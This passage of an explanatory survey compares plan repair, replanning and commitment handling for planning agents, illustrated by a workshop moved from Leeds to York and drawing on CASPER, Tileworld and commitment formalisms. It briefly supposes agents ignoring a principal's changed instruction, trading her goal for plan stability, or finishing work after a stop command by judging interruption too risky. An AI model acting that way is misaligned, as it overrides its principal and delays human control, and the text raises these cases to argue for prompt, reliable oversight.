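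In one of the satellite tests, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had pointed it at its target. The stored methods always put an observation between two calibrations, so REWRITE could not produce a plan that simply calibrated the instrument again, as the other two algorithms did. REWRITE's definition might suit an organisation whose rules, such as one against holding two reservations, apply to the full record of the work. But it can rule out the obvious response when an agent's organiser changes her mind halfway through.

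SHOPFIXER records the dependencies in the plan and uses them to find problems before execution reaches them, checking the conditions on larger tasks as well as those on individual actions. IPyHOPPER simulates the remaining actions and checks only whether each one can go ahead. Suppose the method for a catered workshop requires at least twenty guests, and several people drop out before anyone orders the food. SHOPFIXER would find that the method no longer applies, whereas IPyHOPPER would let the lunch order go ahead as long as the caterer accepted it. So every repair that SHOPFIXER can produce also satisfies IPyHOPPER's definition of a repair, but the reverse is not true.

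The experiments injected random disturbances into plans from three standard test domains, with a limit of 300 seconds per repair. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER solved every satellite problem, and REWRITE solved between 60% and 85% of those that needed repair. IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on small problems, but SHOPFIXER did better as the problems grew. The designers of the twenty rover problems intended them to get progressively harder, and on the last one SHOPFIXER succeeded every time and IPyHOPPER only 36% of the time. REWRITE was often the slowest. The researchers had to write their own version of it, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from its speed because REWRITE's designers had not yet tried to make it efficient.

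The algorithms also failed in different ways. REWRITE failed to repair 99 rover cases but ran out of time in only two of them. In the rest, it proved that no repair existed under its definition. IPyHOPPER failed in 97 cases, 78 of them because time ran out. If an agent tells the organiser that it can't move the workshop to York, she needs to know whether it proved this or ran out of time. She might choose another city if the agent has proved that no hall is free, but a timeout is a reason to let it keep looking.

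### Losing a flight or a hotel

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests IPyHOPPER on a task much closer to the workshop. A traveller has accepted an itinerary, and then a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. The program must return a valid new itinerary or correctly report that none exists. The benchmark has 500 cases with a single disruption. Of these, 125 have no valid itinerary because the traveller had insisted on the hotel that is now unavailable. Another 200 cases, all solvable, have two or three disruptions at once.

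Yuan and colleagues compared three approaches. In LLM-Z3, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver, Z3, looks for an itinerary that meets them, without regard to the old one. IPyHOPPER repairs the accepted itinerary and uses no language model. The third approach, adapted from iTIMO, uses a language model to edit the itinerary by adding, replacing or deleting items. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. Edits and preservation are averages over successful repairs.

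| Approach | One disruption: solved | Edits | Kept | Several disruptions: solved | Edits | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Z3 (new plan) | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER (repair) | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| iTIMO adapter (local edits) | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

For single disruptions, the success rates of LLM-Z3 and IPyHOPPER differed by only one case in 500, too little to favour either. But LLM-Z3 made many more edits, even in the 346 cases that both repaired, where it averaged 6.8 edits and IPyHOPPER made one. With LLM-Z3, a traveller who lost a flight would typically have found nearly six other parts of the trip changed unnecessarily.

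When several things went wrong at once, LLM-Z3 did better than IPyHOPPER only if it used Gemini. With the other two language models, it solved 85.5% and 84.0% of these cases, compared with IPyHOPPER's 89.0%. Some configurations were also bad at recognising impossible requests. The iTIMO adapter with Qwen 3.8 Flash identified only 48% of the unsolvable cases, and LLM-Z3 with DeepSeek V4 Flash identified 68%.

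Some approaches that made few edits still needed a lot of computation. For single disruptions, the iTIMO adapter used roughly 19,000 to 24,000 tokens per case, while LLM-Z3 used about 900 to 1,400. On the 200 cases with several disruptions, IPyHOPPER took a median of 2.3 seconds but reached the 300-second limit in 12.

This is good evidence that replanning can discard much more than it needs to, but it doesn't show that this is unavoidable. Yuan and colleagues gave LLM-Z3 no objective of staying close to the old itinerary, while they set up IPyHOPPER to look for replacements for the disrupted items. A solver that penalised unnecessary changes, as in Saetti and Scala's translation, might have kept much more. The travellers also never changed their minds, and none had set off. Replanning is harder than in any of these cases when an organiser moves a workshop after the agent has booked a hall.

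### Putting a price on changes

A repaired plan usually preserves more, but it may be worse in other ways, so an agent needs some way to weigh the two. Tewari derives a rule for this. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, but the derivation is short enough to check by hand. It uses these quantities:

- d is the depth of the damage, meaning the share of the plan in the validation footprint. It runs from 0 to 1.
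- n is the number of actions remaining in the old plan.
- V is the value of carrying out the best plan available after the change.
- Δ(d) is the amount by which the repaired plan falls short of V.
- cR(d) is the cost of working out a repair, including any delay, and cP is the cost of working out a new plan.
- δR(d) and δP are the plan distances that result from repairing and replanning, each divided by n.
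- σ is the stability price, the cost that each unit of plan distance imposes on people or other agents who rely on the old plan.

After subtracting all the costs, repairing is worth

V − Δ(d) − cR(d) − σnδR(d),

and replanning is worth

V − cP − σnδP.

Subtracting the second from the first removes V. The agent should repair when

[cP − cR(d)] − Δ(d) + σn[δP − δR(d)] > 0.

The first bracket is the planning effort saved by repairing the plan, Δ(d) is the quality lost by repairing it, and the last term is the value of disturbing people less.

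For the workshop, nδR is 8 and nδP is 12, so the last term is 4σ. Suppose the fresh plan would save the organiser £200 after allowing for the cost of producing either plan. The repair is better if σ is more than £50 per changed action. If the planner's actions name the city, so that both plans have a distance of 12, the last term is zero and no value of σ can make the repair better. The plan the organiser gets could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about how to write down the actions.

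Tewari assumes that as the damage gets deeper, repairing takes more work, produces a worse plan and changes more actions. The left side of the inequality then falls as d increases, so it can cross zero only once. The agent therefore repairs shallow damage and replans after deep damage. If a new plan would be worth less than some outside option, such as handing the problem back to a person, the agent should take that option unless repairing is worth more.

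In Tewari's baseline example, n = 30, cP = 3, cR(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5, δP = 0.8 and δR(d) = 0.25d. The condition becomes

3 − 6d^1.2 − 8d^1.5 + 30σ(0.8 − 0.25d) > 0.

With σ = 0, replanning becomes better than repair at a depth of about 0.32. With σ = 0.25, it does so at about 0.65. Once σ reaches about 0.67, repair is at least as good at every depth. The move to York affects six of eight steps, a depth of 0.75. For a 30-action plan with that depth of damage, under the baseline numbers, a new plan is better until σ reaches about 0.35.

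Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the formula rather than estimating them from a real agent, so 0.32 is not a recommended setting. The formula is useful because it gives a single switching point and the direction in which each quantity moves it. A designer could take cR and cP from an agent's logs. Estimating Δ is harder because it requires occasionally both repairing and replanning after the same disruption, then comparing the results.

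The agent may not know the depth, and measuring it takes time. Tewari shows that measuring is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose that in the baseline case with σ = 0.25 the depth is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.85. Without measuring, the agent would do slightly better to replan. If it measures and finds 0.45, it can gain about 3.4 by repairing instead. This happens half the time, so the measurement is worth up to about 1.7, more than half the cost of a new plan. If both possible depths were above 0.65, the measurement would be worthless because the agent would replan either way.

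### When new plans cost almost nothing

Language models can make new plans cheap to produce. In Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, LLM-Z3 already used far fewer tokens to build a whole new itinerary than the iTIMO adapter used to change one item. If cP falls to zero and σ is also zero, the condition for repair becomes

−cR(d) − Δ(d) > 0,

which is false for any damage at all. A new plan then costs nothing, it is at least as good as the repaired one, and the model contains nobody who minds the difference. The agent should replan after every disturbance, however small. The one exception is damage so slight that the repair is also free and loses no quality, in which case the two options tie.

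When σ is above zero, the term σn[δP − δR(d)] remains and can still outweigh the other costs. An agent that can plan at no cost should therefore stick to its old plan only for the sake of people or other agents who rely on it. Cushing and Kambhampati argued informally in 2005 that the usual reasons for preserving a plan depend on the presence of other agents, and Tewari formalizes that argument.

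In the workshop, an agent that can replan easily and has no penalty for changing the plan might respond to a request for a vegetarian lunch by also changing the running order, because the new order saves five minutes. The speakers would then have to rearrange their day for a benefit they might not notice. To avoid this, someone has to set the penalty, σ, and the organiser probably knows better than the agent how much a change will inconvenience her speakers. But using the same penalty for every change is crude, because she might happily accept ten different badges to avoid one more call to the keynote speaker.

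### Keeping a plan that nobody would choose now

The agent can also carry on without revising the plan. Suppose the York plan is in place and another caterer offers the same lunch for £20 less. If changing the order would take £50 worth of the organiser's time, the agent should keep the existing caterer, even though it would pick the cheaper one if it were planning from scratch. Tewari extends the model to repeated disturbances and finds this pattern whenever every revision has some minimum cost and abandoning the work is not already the best choice. Mismatches between the plan and the world build up, and the agent tolerates them while they are small. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis, borrowing "hysteresis" from economists, who use it for delays in adjustment caused by fixed costs.

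If the organiser must review any revised plan, and the review takes the same amount of work whether the agent repairs the plan or makes a new one, the review gives the agent no reason to choose the less disruptive revision. For it to do so, the work has to increase with the number of changes. A lengthy approval process does encourage the agent to put up with small problems, because the agent can avoid a review only by leaving the plan alone.

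Repairs may also make later repairs less attractive. After several changes, the workshop might have trains booked to fit a programme that no longer exists and a lunch break placed to suit a caterer who has dropped out. Tewari calls this accumulated awkwardness patch debt. In the model, each repair adds to the running cost of the plan, while replanning clears the debt. If the debt can grow large enough to exceed the extra cost of replanning, a run of repairs always ends in a new plan. If it levels off below that point, repairing the plan indefinitely can be best. Tewari assumes that every repair adds debt, and acknowledges that a repair that tidied up the plan would break the pattern.

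More frequent disturbances usually made the agent in Tewari's model more tolerant of mismatches. In 22 of 25 randomly drawn sets of parameter values, a higher chance of disturbance widened the range in which the agent did nothing. This is probably because a repaired plan won't last long if another disturbance is likely to follow soon.

This reasoning works for a caterer's prices but not for an organiser's instructions. In Tewari's model, an agent may keep its old plan after any disturbance if the penalty for revising it would exceed the benefit. If the agent applied that rule to "make it York", a high enough penalty would give it a reason to stay in Leeds. The organiser has already decided on York, so the agent can use the penalty only to choose between a repaired York plan and a new one.

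## When the agent takes notice of a change

The organiser's message has no effect until the agent reads it. If the agent checks its messages only after finishing the plan, it will learn about the change to York after the registration desk has been set up in Leeds. Planners built for a changing world take in new information much more often, but most of it is about the world rather than about what someone wants.

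### Where a message enters the loop

desJardins, Durfee and colleagues (1999), in *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning*, argue that a complex, changing environment calls for continual planning, in which the agent also allows for uncertainty about the present and future state. They expect that hard problems may need human planners to collaborate with several programs. A collaborator contributes to the solution, whereas the organiser decides what counts as one.

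A typical continual-planning loop has five steps:

1. Sense: collect observations and the results of recent actions.
2. Update: revise the record of the current state and the goals.
3. Check: work out whether the rest of the plan still reaches the goals.
4. Revise: if it does not, change the plan.
5. Act: start the next action, then return to step 1.

If the agent reads messages at step 1 and lets them change the goals at step 2, "make it York" waits for one turn of the loop at most. Some loops have no such route. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, describes an early one called PLANEX, which ran plans on the robot Shakey in the 1970s. For each point in a plan, PLANEX stored the facts that had to be true for the remaining actions to reach the goal. On each turn it looked for the latest point whose facts all held, and carried out the action there. It could therefore skip actions that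 good luck had made unnecessary and repeat ones that had failed. (It could also repeat an action forever, if the model credited the action with an effect it never had.)

Suppose PLANEX were running the workshop when the organiser sent her message. The six remaining steps need a reserved hall in Leeds and confirmed speakers. Both facts are still true after her message, so the check succeeds and the agent buys tickets to Leeds. PLANEX worked out its stored facts from the old goal, so checking them against the world cannot reveal that the goal has changed. Fritz mentions a change of goal as something that can upset a plan during execution, and calls it a subtler cause than an outside event.

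*Details of the CFOR Planner* (Gratch, 2002) describes a planner, applied to military domains, that can accept new goals during execution. The planner stores its goals in the plan as preconditions of a dummy final task. Rules can add or retract these goals while the plan runs, and the planner treats a new goal like any other unmet precondition. But at each step it chooses among several kinds of move, including adding a task, retracting an earlier decision and starting a task that is ready. Unless the designer gives the new goal priority, the planner could start another Leeds task before dealing with York.

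### CASPER and the near-term window

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed CASPER to make spacecraft respond faster than batch planning allowed. In batch planning, the software plans a long stretch of time, executes that plan, and plans the next stretch shortly before the first one ends. *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of the Deep Space One probe's planner, which needed about four hours to produce a three-day plan. If something went wrong early on, the spacecraft had to manage without a valid plan until the new one was ready.

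CASPER keeps one plan and updates it continually. A new goal or sensor reading can arrive at any time, and the software then adds the change to the plan, projects its effects forward and looks for conflicts, such as two activities that together need more battery power than the lander has. It removes the conflicts by iterative repair, a search that starts from the flawed plan and makes local changes, for example moving an activity, until the plan works. The planning engine came from ASPEN, a ground-based system. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how CASPER later ran on board the Earth Observing-1 satellite.

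The spacecraft keeps executing the old plan while the CASPER planner repairs it, so the planner might move an activity that has already started. To prevent this, CASPER may not move or alter any activity due to begin within the next few seconds, and it must finish each repair before that time runs out. New goals, sensor updates and requests to replan go into one queue, which CASPER processes in order of arrival.

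These rules determine how long an operator might wait between sending "stop" and seeing the system stop. Let q be the time the message spends in the queue, T the length of the window and d the length of the longest activity. When the planner reaches the message, everything due to start within the next T seconds is already fixed, so one last activity could start as late as q + T after the operator sent it. CASPER can respond to unexpected changes only at the boundaries between activities, so that activity then runs to its end. The longest possible delay is

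q + T + d.

Suppose q is one second, T is five seconds and the longest activity is half an hour of drilling. The operator might wait 30 minutes and 6 seconds, and removing the window would save only five seconds. Splitting the drilling into three-minute activities would save 27 minutes, provided it is safe to stop between them. Chien and colleagues call the restriction to activity boundaries a significant limitation and mention splitting as the available workaround.

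The same holds for the workshop. If "book the speakers' trains" is a single activity covering six tickets, the agent may buy all six after the organiser has told it to stop. If each ticket is a separate activity, the agent buys at most the one it is working on and any that fall inside the window.

### A longer or shorter window

A long window gives the planner more time to find a good repair, but the agent keeps carrying out the old plan until the window ends. If the window is five minutes and the agent buys one ticket a minute, the organiser could pay for five more tickets to Leeds after asking for York.

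If the window is too short, the planner might delete a ticket from the plan while the agent is paying for it. The plan would then omit a ticket the organiser had paid for, and any later repair would start from a false record. The window therefore can't safely be shorter than the time the planner needs to finish a revision.

The speed of revision therefore matters for control as well as efficiency. Chien and colleagues compared CASPER with two batch methods on a simulated comet lander, which had about 80 hours to drill for samples, heat them in ovens and send the data to an orbiter. Drilling times, power use and transmission rates varied at random, and ovens could fail. "Batch replanning" stopped and planned from scratch whenever an activity failed, while "batch planning" made one plan and ignored everything that happened afterwards.

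| Method | Invalid commands per run | Science goals achieved | Average time to correct the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 2.4 | 20.1 | 1.1 seconds |
| Batch replanning | 18.0 | 13.7 | 20.1 seconds |
| Batch planning | 54.8 | 2.2 | Never corrected |

(The paper's overall table gives 6.7 goals for batch replanning, but its separate results for best-guess and pessimistic estimates average 13.7, and every other figure in the overall table matches such an average. The 6.7 looks like a misprint.)

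A planner that takes 20 seconds on average needs a window of at least 20 seconds, and probably a much longer one to cover its slow cases. CASPER could work with a window of a few seconds. However, its tests ran on a workstation, which is much faster than a spacecraft's processor, and they focused on updates from the simulated lander. CASPER's queue also accepts new goals, but the results don't show how well it handles a person who changes her mind.

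The window can differ between activities. Chien and colleagues say their architecture could fix some classes of activity earlier than others, or allow changes to an activity's details after it is too late to move it. For example, an agent could leave the number of badges open until the printer starts, but fix a hall booking as soon as it begins negotiating.

A stop also doesn't have to wait for the planner, because holding back the next command doesn't require a new plan. In CASPER, a separate execution process issues the commands, so a designer could send "stop" straight to that process. This would remove both q and T from the delay, leaving only the wait for the activity already under way.

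### Why an agent should not keep reopening its plan

If reading news often is good, the agent might as well reconsider everything on every turn of the loop. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain why it shouldn't. Deliberation takes time, and while an agent deliberates the world may change in ways that undermine its reasoning. A plan reduces the amount of deliberation needed. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there, ignore invitations that clash with it, and assume in her other plans that she will be there. She gets these benefits only if she does not keep asking herself whether to attend. Plans should therefore be stable, in the sense of being relatively resistant to reconsideration. ("Stable" in the earlier sense, of a small plan distance, describes how much a revision changes. Here it describes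 how readily the agent considers a revision at all.)

Plans rest on incomplete knowledge, so the agent must sometimes reopen them. Bratman and colleagues propose two mechanisms that run side by side. A compatibility filter rejects options that conflict with the current plan. A filter override lists conditions under which the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and weighs that part against the option.

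They illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display and finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is clearly worthwhile, because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a new tube. In another case, Rosie discovers that the old tube is repairable and, after long deliberation, concludes that repair is slightly better than replacement. The small benefit doesn't make up for the time spent deliberating. In a third, Rosie finds a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought, and doesn't stop to compare them. Whether that was a mistake depends on how long the comparison would have taken.

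No setting of the override handles all of these cases correctly, because the agent can't know whether reconsidering will lead to a worthwhile change until it has deliberated. A more sensitive override catches more opportunities but wastes more time. The best setting depends on the agent's surroundings, so it has to be found by experiment.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for such experiments. A robot carries tiles around a grid and fills holes with them for points, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher chooses. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when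 the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time on deliberation that rarely changed anything. When the world changed faster, cautious agents could do better because they gave up sooner on holes that had vanished.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated and extended the work in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times. Each run lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the robot takes to move one unit of distance.

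The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was modest, and at the slowest and fastest rates it was not statistically significant. Between those extremes, the advantage grew and then shrank as the rate increased. Pollack explains that in a slow world there are few new options to ignore, and plenty of time to consider them anyway. As the pace increases, commitment spares the agent more deliberation. At the fastest rates, the agent completes so few tasks that missing a good opportunity lowers its score substantially, which offsets some of the benefit of deliberating less.

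Commitment can help even when it makes the agent sometimes pass up a better option, at least in a world of tiles and holes. CASPER's results also support this. Its simulated lander produced about 18,000 updates per run, mostly battery readings, and on average only 86 of them caused a conflict that the planner had to deal with. An agent that deliberated about all 18,000 would have wasted nearly all of that effort.

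### A separate channel for the principal

In Tileworld, a robot that ignores a hole loses at most the points for that hole, and its designers can decide that an occasional loss is worth the time saved. The organiser's message is different because it is an instruction, and nobody gives instructions in Tileworld. She has decided where the workshop will be, so an agent that ignores her to save time will spend that time on a workshop she no longer wants.

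A message from the organiser has to change the agent's goal before the agent compares its options, so adding the message to the list of conditions that trigger the override isn't enough. In Bratman and colleagues' design, an override only makes the agent deliberate, and they point out that the agent may then decide to keep its original intention. That is right for Rosie and the spare tube. But if the agent treated York as one more option, it could compare York with Leeds, note that it had already paid for the Leeds hall, and carry on with Leeds. Once the goal has changed, the agent can still deliberate about how to hold a workshop in York.

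Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent might eventually make its own override less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation. This would be sensible for news about the world. But if the agent treated the organiser's messages the same way, it would become less responsive to her after she had asked several questions without changing anything, even though her next message might be the one about York.

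A better arrangement gives the principal a separate channel, which the agent reads before it starts each action and at intervals during any long period of planning. The checks during planning matter because a planner that takes four hours, as Deep Space One's did, could otherwise spend most of them on a goal that somebody has already withdrawn. Checking for a message takes much less computation than reconsidering a plan, so the agent loses little by doing it constantly. Its designers can then let it reconsider its plan as rarely as they like when caterers' prices or train times change, and it will still respond to the organiser at once.

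The channel must carry only the principal's messages. If anyone could write to it, checking it at every step would make the agent easier for strangers to redirect. A speaker's email asking for York is ordinary information, which the agent can treat as boldly or cautiously as any other.

### Stopping a drill halfway

The comet lander is a harder test, because obeying some messages immediately could do damage. Suppose the operators' "stop" arrives 12 minutes into 30 minutes of drilling. CASPER would keep drilling for another 18 minutes, because its model does not predict what state the lander would be in if the drilling stopped early. Cutting the power at once might leave the drill stuck in the ice, and the lander has to take off to return a sample to the orbiter.

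Even so, the danger gives the lander no reason to delay reading the message. If it reads the message at minute 12, it can cancel everything after the current activity, report that it is still drilling, and stop at the earliest safe point. The designers can add more of these points by dividing up the work. Sampling already has some, since the drill collects each sample in five separate one-centimetre passes, but the model treats the drilling itself as one block.

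When a task goes wrong in CFOR, its status changes from "executing" to "failing", and only later to "failed". While the task is failing, the planner can send commands to abort it and leave the equipment in a coherent state. A similar status for stopped tasks would let the operators distinguish a drill that is withdrawing from one that has not received the message.

If the agent alone decides when an interruption is too dangerous, though, it can justify finishing almost anything. The designers should therefore decide in advance which activities may continue after a stop command, and for how long, much as CASPER's window is a set number of seconds. The operators may also know something the lander does not, such as that the ground beneath it is giving way, when losing the drill would be the better outcome. Radio signals can take many minutes to reach a comet, so the lander can't usefully ask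 the operators which risk they prefer. The operators need two commands, one to stop at the next safe point and one to stop immediately whatever the damage.

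## Promises already made to other people and agents

When the organiser moves the workshop to York, the Leeds venue and the speakers may all lose something, although none of them can direct the agent. A repair with a small plan distance can still break a promise to them, because plan distance counts the actions removed or added, and a promise can depend on just one action. Suppose the agent has promised a speaker that she can leave at three. A repair that replaces only her slot has a distance of 2 and breaks the promise, while one that replaces the caterer, the badges and the trains has a distance of 6 and may keep it.

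*Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) describes a similar case with two delivery agents. The first plans to drive a package to a city in a van, and tells the second that the van will be there at time 500. The second plans to use the van to take the package on to a village that trucks can't reach. Then the first agent loses its driver, and the van is found to be in another village nearby. A new driver can either take a truck already at hand or walk to fetch the van. The truck plan has a distance of 10 from the original plan and the van plan 14, so a planner that minimises distance picks the truck. The first agent then finishes 88 time units sooner, but the second finds no van waiting and loses 368.

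### Commitments as goals with a price

Cushing and Kambhampati argued in 2005 that replanning differs from ordinary planning in its sensitivity to commitments. Most researchers had treated replanning as a way to save computation, and Fox and colleagues would soon argue for plan stability. Talamadupula, Cushing and colleagues developed the commitment view. In their account, commitments can arise because a plan changes the world that others must plan in, because others build their own plans on it, because it comes with limits on time or cost, or because the agent has paid something up front. The last source goes beyond promises, since an agent that forfeits its own deposit may let nobody down.

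They represent each commitment as a soft goal, meaning a goal that the planner may leave unmet at a price. If every commitment were a hard goal, the planner would often find no plan at all. No plan can honour a promise to meet in a hall that has flooded, for example. Soft goals also let some promises matter more than others, because each can have its own reward for keeping it and its own penalty for breaking it. The planner looks for the plan with the highest net benefit:

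net benefit = rewards for goals met − penalties for goals missed − cost of the actions.

If the penalty for dropping the Leeds caterer is 30, and paying the firm to drive to York costs 50 more than hiring someone local, the planner drops the caterer. With a penalty of 80, it would pay for the drive. Tewari's stability price can't make this distinction because it applies the same penalty to every changed action.

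The danger is that the principal's own goals can also be given penalties, which lets the planner trade them away. In their early experiments, Talamadupula and colleagues gave each ordinary goal a reward of 500 and a penalty of 1,000, and set a penalty of 1,000 for each old action missing from the new plan. Missing an ordinary goal therefore lowered a plan's score by 1,500, while dropping two old actions lowered it by 2,000. Ignoring action costs, the planner would give up a goal to keep two old actions. That hardly matters in a benchmark, but if "the workshop is in York" were one of those goals, two bookings in Leeds could outweigh it. The organiser's goal therefore has to be a hard constraint, and if no York plan exists, the agent should tell her.

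### Three kinds of replanning in one warehouse

Planners would not need to represent commitments separately if plans that stayed close to the original usually kept its commitments. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, tested this by translating three kinds of replanning into a form that a single planner could solve. Restart replanning added nothing to the new problem. Similarity replanning added a soft goal for each action in the old plan, which the new plan met by including that action. Commitment-sensitive replanning added a soft goal for each relevant fact that the old plan would have brought about, which the new plan could meet with any action that had the same result.

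The test domain was an automated warehouse where forklifts take packages off shelves and transports carry them to packagers. Packages can fall off, and vehicles can break down and need a tow truck. Four kinds of fact counted as commitments: a forklift holding a package, a package being on a transport, a tow truck towing a vehicle, and a package reaching a packager. Each broken commitment carried a penalty of one unit. The test set had 48 problems, four for each number of packages from 1 to 12, with a limit of 90 minutes per problem.

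Restart was faster than the other two methods by orders of magnitude, and similarity replanning was very slow even on small problems. Similarity replanning produced the plans closest to the originals, as expected, but it generally broke the most commitments, even more than restart, which ignored the old plan. The researchers give two reasons. Even the closest new plan has to differ somewhere, and the actions it changes may be the ones others were relying on. An action kept from the old plan may also no longer achieve its purpose, because the world has changed.

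This is good evidence that similarity can be a poor substitute for keeping commitments, but it comes from one domain that the researchers designed themselves. Their definition of a commitment was also crude. A forklift holding a package counted as a commitment even if nobody was waiting for the package, and the commitment counted as kept however late the package arrived. Under that rule, the traveller in the Las Vegas example would keep the promise to the friend by passing through the airport after the friend had gone home. The disruptions were also all accidents, rather than instructions to send the packages somewhere else.

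### Keeping the same van

Commitment-sensitive replanning needs a list of commitments. Babli and colleagues point out that an agent can compile one only by publishing its plan and hearing back from everyone who relies on it. Their own method avoids the need for a list by trying to reuse the objects in the old plan, such as the van, assuming that other agents may be counting on them.

To compare two actions a′ and a, the method adds 1 for each object in a that also appears in a′, 0.5 for each object that has only a substitute of the same type, and 1 if both are the same kind of action. Call the result s(a′, a), and let u(a′, a) be the number of different objects and action names in the pair. The distance from a new action to the old plan π is the distance to its closest match:

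δ(a′, π) = min_{a∈π} [1 − s(a′, a)/u(a′, a)].

The "plan commitment" distance of a new plan is the average of δ over its actions. In a five-step delivery, changing only the truck gives a distance of 0.270 and changing both truck and driver gives 0.457, while ordinary plan distance is 10 in both cases. In the van example, fetching the van scores 0.40 and taking the truck scores 0.57, so the method ranks fetching the van as the better plan.

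Because the distance is an average, a planner can lower it by padding the plan with familiar but useless actions. Babli and colleagues encountered this problem, so they made their planner, C-TFLAP, alternate between searching for a small distance and searching for a short plan. The average also covers only the actions in the new plan. A plan that kept half the old actions and dropped the rest would have a distance of zero if it still reached the agent's goals, regardless of what other people had expected from the dropped actions.

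The researchers tested the method in 60 trials, 20 in each of three domains, with two agents per trial. In the first domain, the agents shared delivery vehicles; in the second, Mars rovers shared cameras and sampling tools; and in the third, robots relied on each other to unlock doors. In each trial, the first agent's plan failed, that agent repaired it, and the researchers recorded what happened to the second agent. Times are averages for each domain.

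| Domain | Method | Trials where the second agent's plan failed | Time lost by first agent | Time lost by second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Replanning | 17 | 34.7 | 415.6 |
| Delivery | Stability repair | 16 | 53.5 | 745.8 |
| Delivery | Commitment repair | 7 | 134.4 | 94.5 |
| Rovers | Replanning | 12 | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Rovers | Stability repair | 12 | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| Rovers | Commitment repair | 12 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
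| Doors | Replanning | 13 | 20.0 | 333.3 |
| Doors | Stability repair | 13 | 20.0 | 333.3 |
| Doors | Commitment repair | 0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

In the delivery domain, the first agent lost about 100 more time units with commitment repair than with replanning, while the second lost about 321 fewer. An agent that looked only at its own schedule would have no reason to accept that trade. In the rover domain, commitment repair did not prevent any failures, but the second rover usually recovered without losing time. In four of the delivery trials, the two agents together lost more time with commitment repair than with replanning.

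Babli and colleagues designed the domains so that agents could interfere with each other. They also used a different planner for each method, so some of the difference may come from the planners. When a person changes the plan, the method treats everything the old plan used as worth keeping, which is right for the workshop's speakers but wrong for the hall in Leeds. Babli and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the objects that matter to other agents. The planner must then be able to identify those objects, and a record of who has been promised what would help.

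### Who owes what to whom

Munindar Singh and other researchers on multi-agent systems have developed a formal version of such a record. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent),

which means that the debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. This is a relationship between two parties, unlike the commitment of a bold Tileworld robot to its own plan. For the workshop, one entry might be C(organiser, caterer, lunch delivered, bill paid). The commitment is conditional until the lunch arrives. After that it is "detached", meaning that the condition has been met and the organiser owes the money. If the antecedent fails, for instance because the caterer misses the deadline for delivery, the commitment expires.

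The main operations in this tradition are as follows.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment becomes active |
| Discharge | Usually the debtor | The consequent comes true and the commitment is satisfied |
| Suspend | Debtor | The commitment is on hold until the debtor reactivates it |
| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends, and counts as violated if it was detached |
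| Release | Creditor | The commitment ends without a violation |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another party takes over the debtor's side |

The agent placed the order on the organiser's behalf, so the record should name her as the debtor, the one bound by the promise. She can then decide to cancel. If the agent recorded itself as the debtor, it would have a promise of its own to weigh against her instruction.

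The organiser's message changes the agent's goal, but only the caterer can release her from her obligations in Leeds.

The formal rule for violations can also miss real losses. If the organiser cancels after the caterer has bought the food but before it delivers the lunch, the antecedent is still false, so the commitment ends with no recorded violation, even though the caterer has lost money. Covering that loss requires a second commitment, such as one to pay for ingredients if the organiser cancels after Tuesday. Meneguzzi and colleagues treat refunds similarly. A merchant owes a refund if the customer returns the goods, and the refund should match the goods returned and ordinarily not exceed what the customer has paid.

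*Hierarchical Planning about Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Meneguzzi and Singh, 2013) turns these operations into actions that a planner can use, each with a cost. In its example, a customer wants goods and a merchant wants money. The customer could make the goods and the merchant could earn interest at a bank, for a total cost of 40. The total is 3 if the customer commits to pay on delivery, the merchant sends the goods, and the customer pays. The planner creates the commitment because it is the lowest-cost way for both to get what they want.

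The agent could also cancel a commitment for the same reason. Cancelling costs 10 in the model, whether or not the creditor has already done its part. The numbers are illustrative, and a designer could set a higher cost for a violation. But the model also assumes that everyone cooperates to minimise the total cost, and a caterer in Leeds has no reason to do that. The planner can detect conflicts between goals and commitments, such as an instruction to hold the workshop in York after a promise to hold it in Leeds, but it can't suggest how to resolve them.

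### When an agent may break a promise

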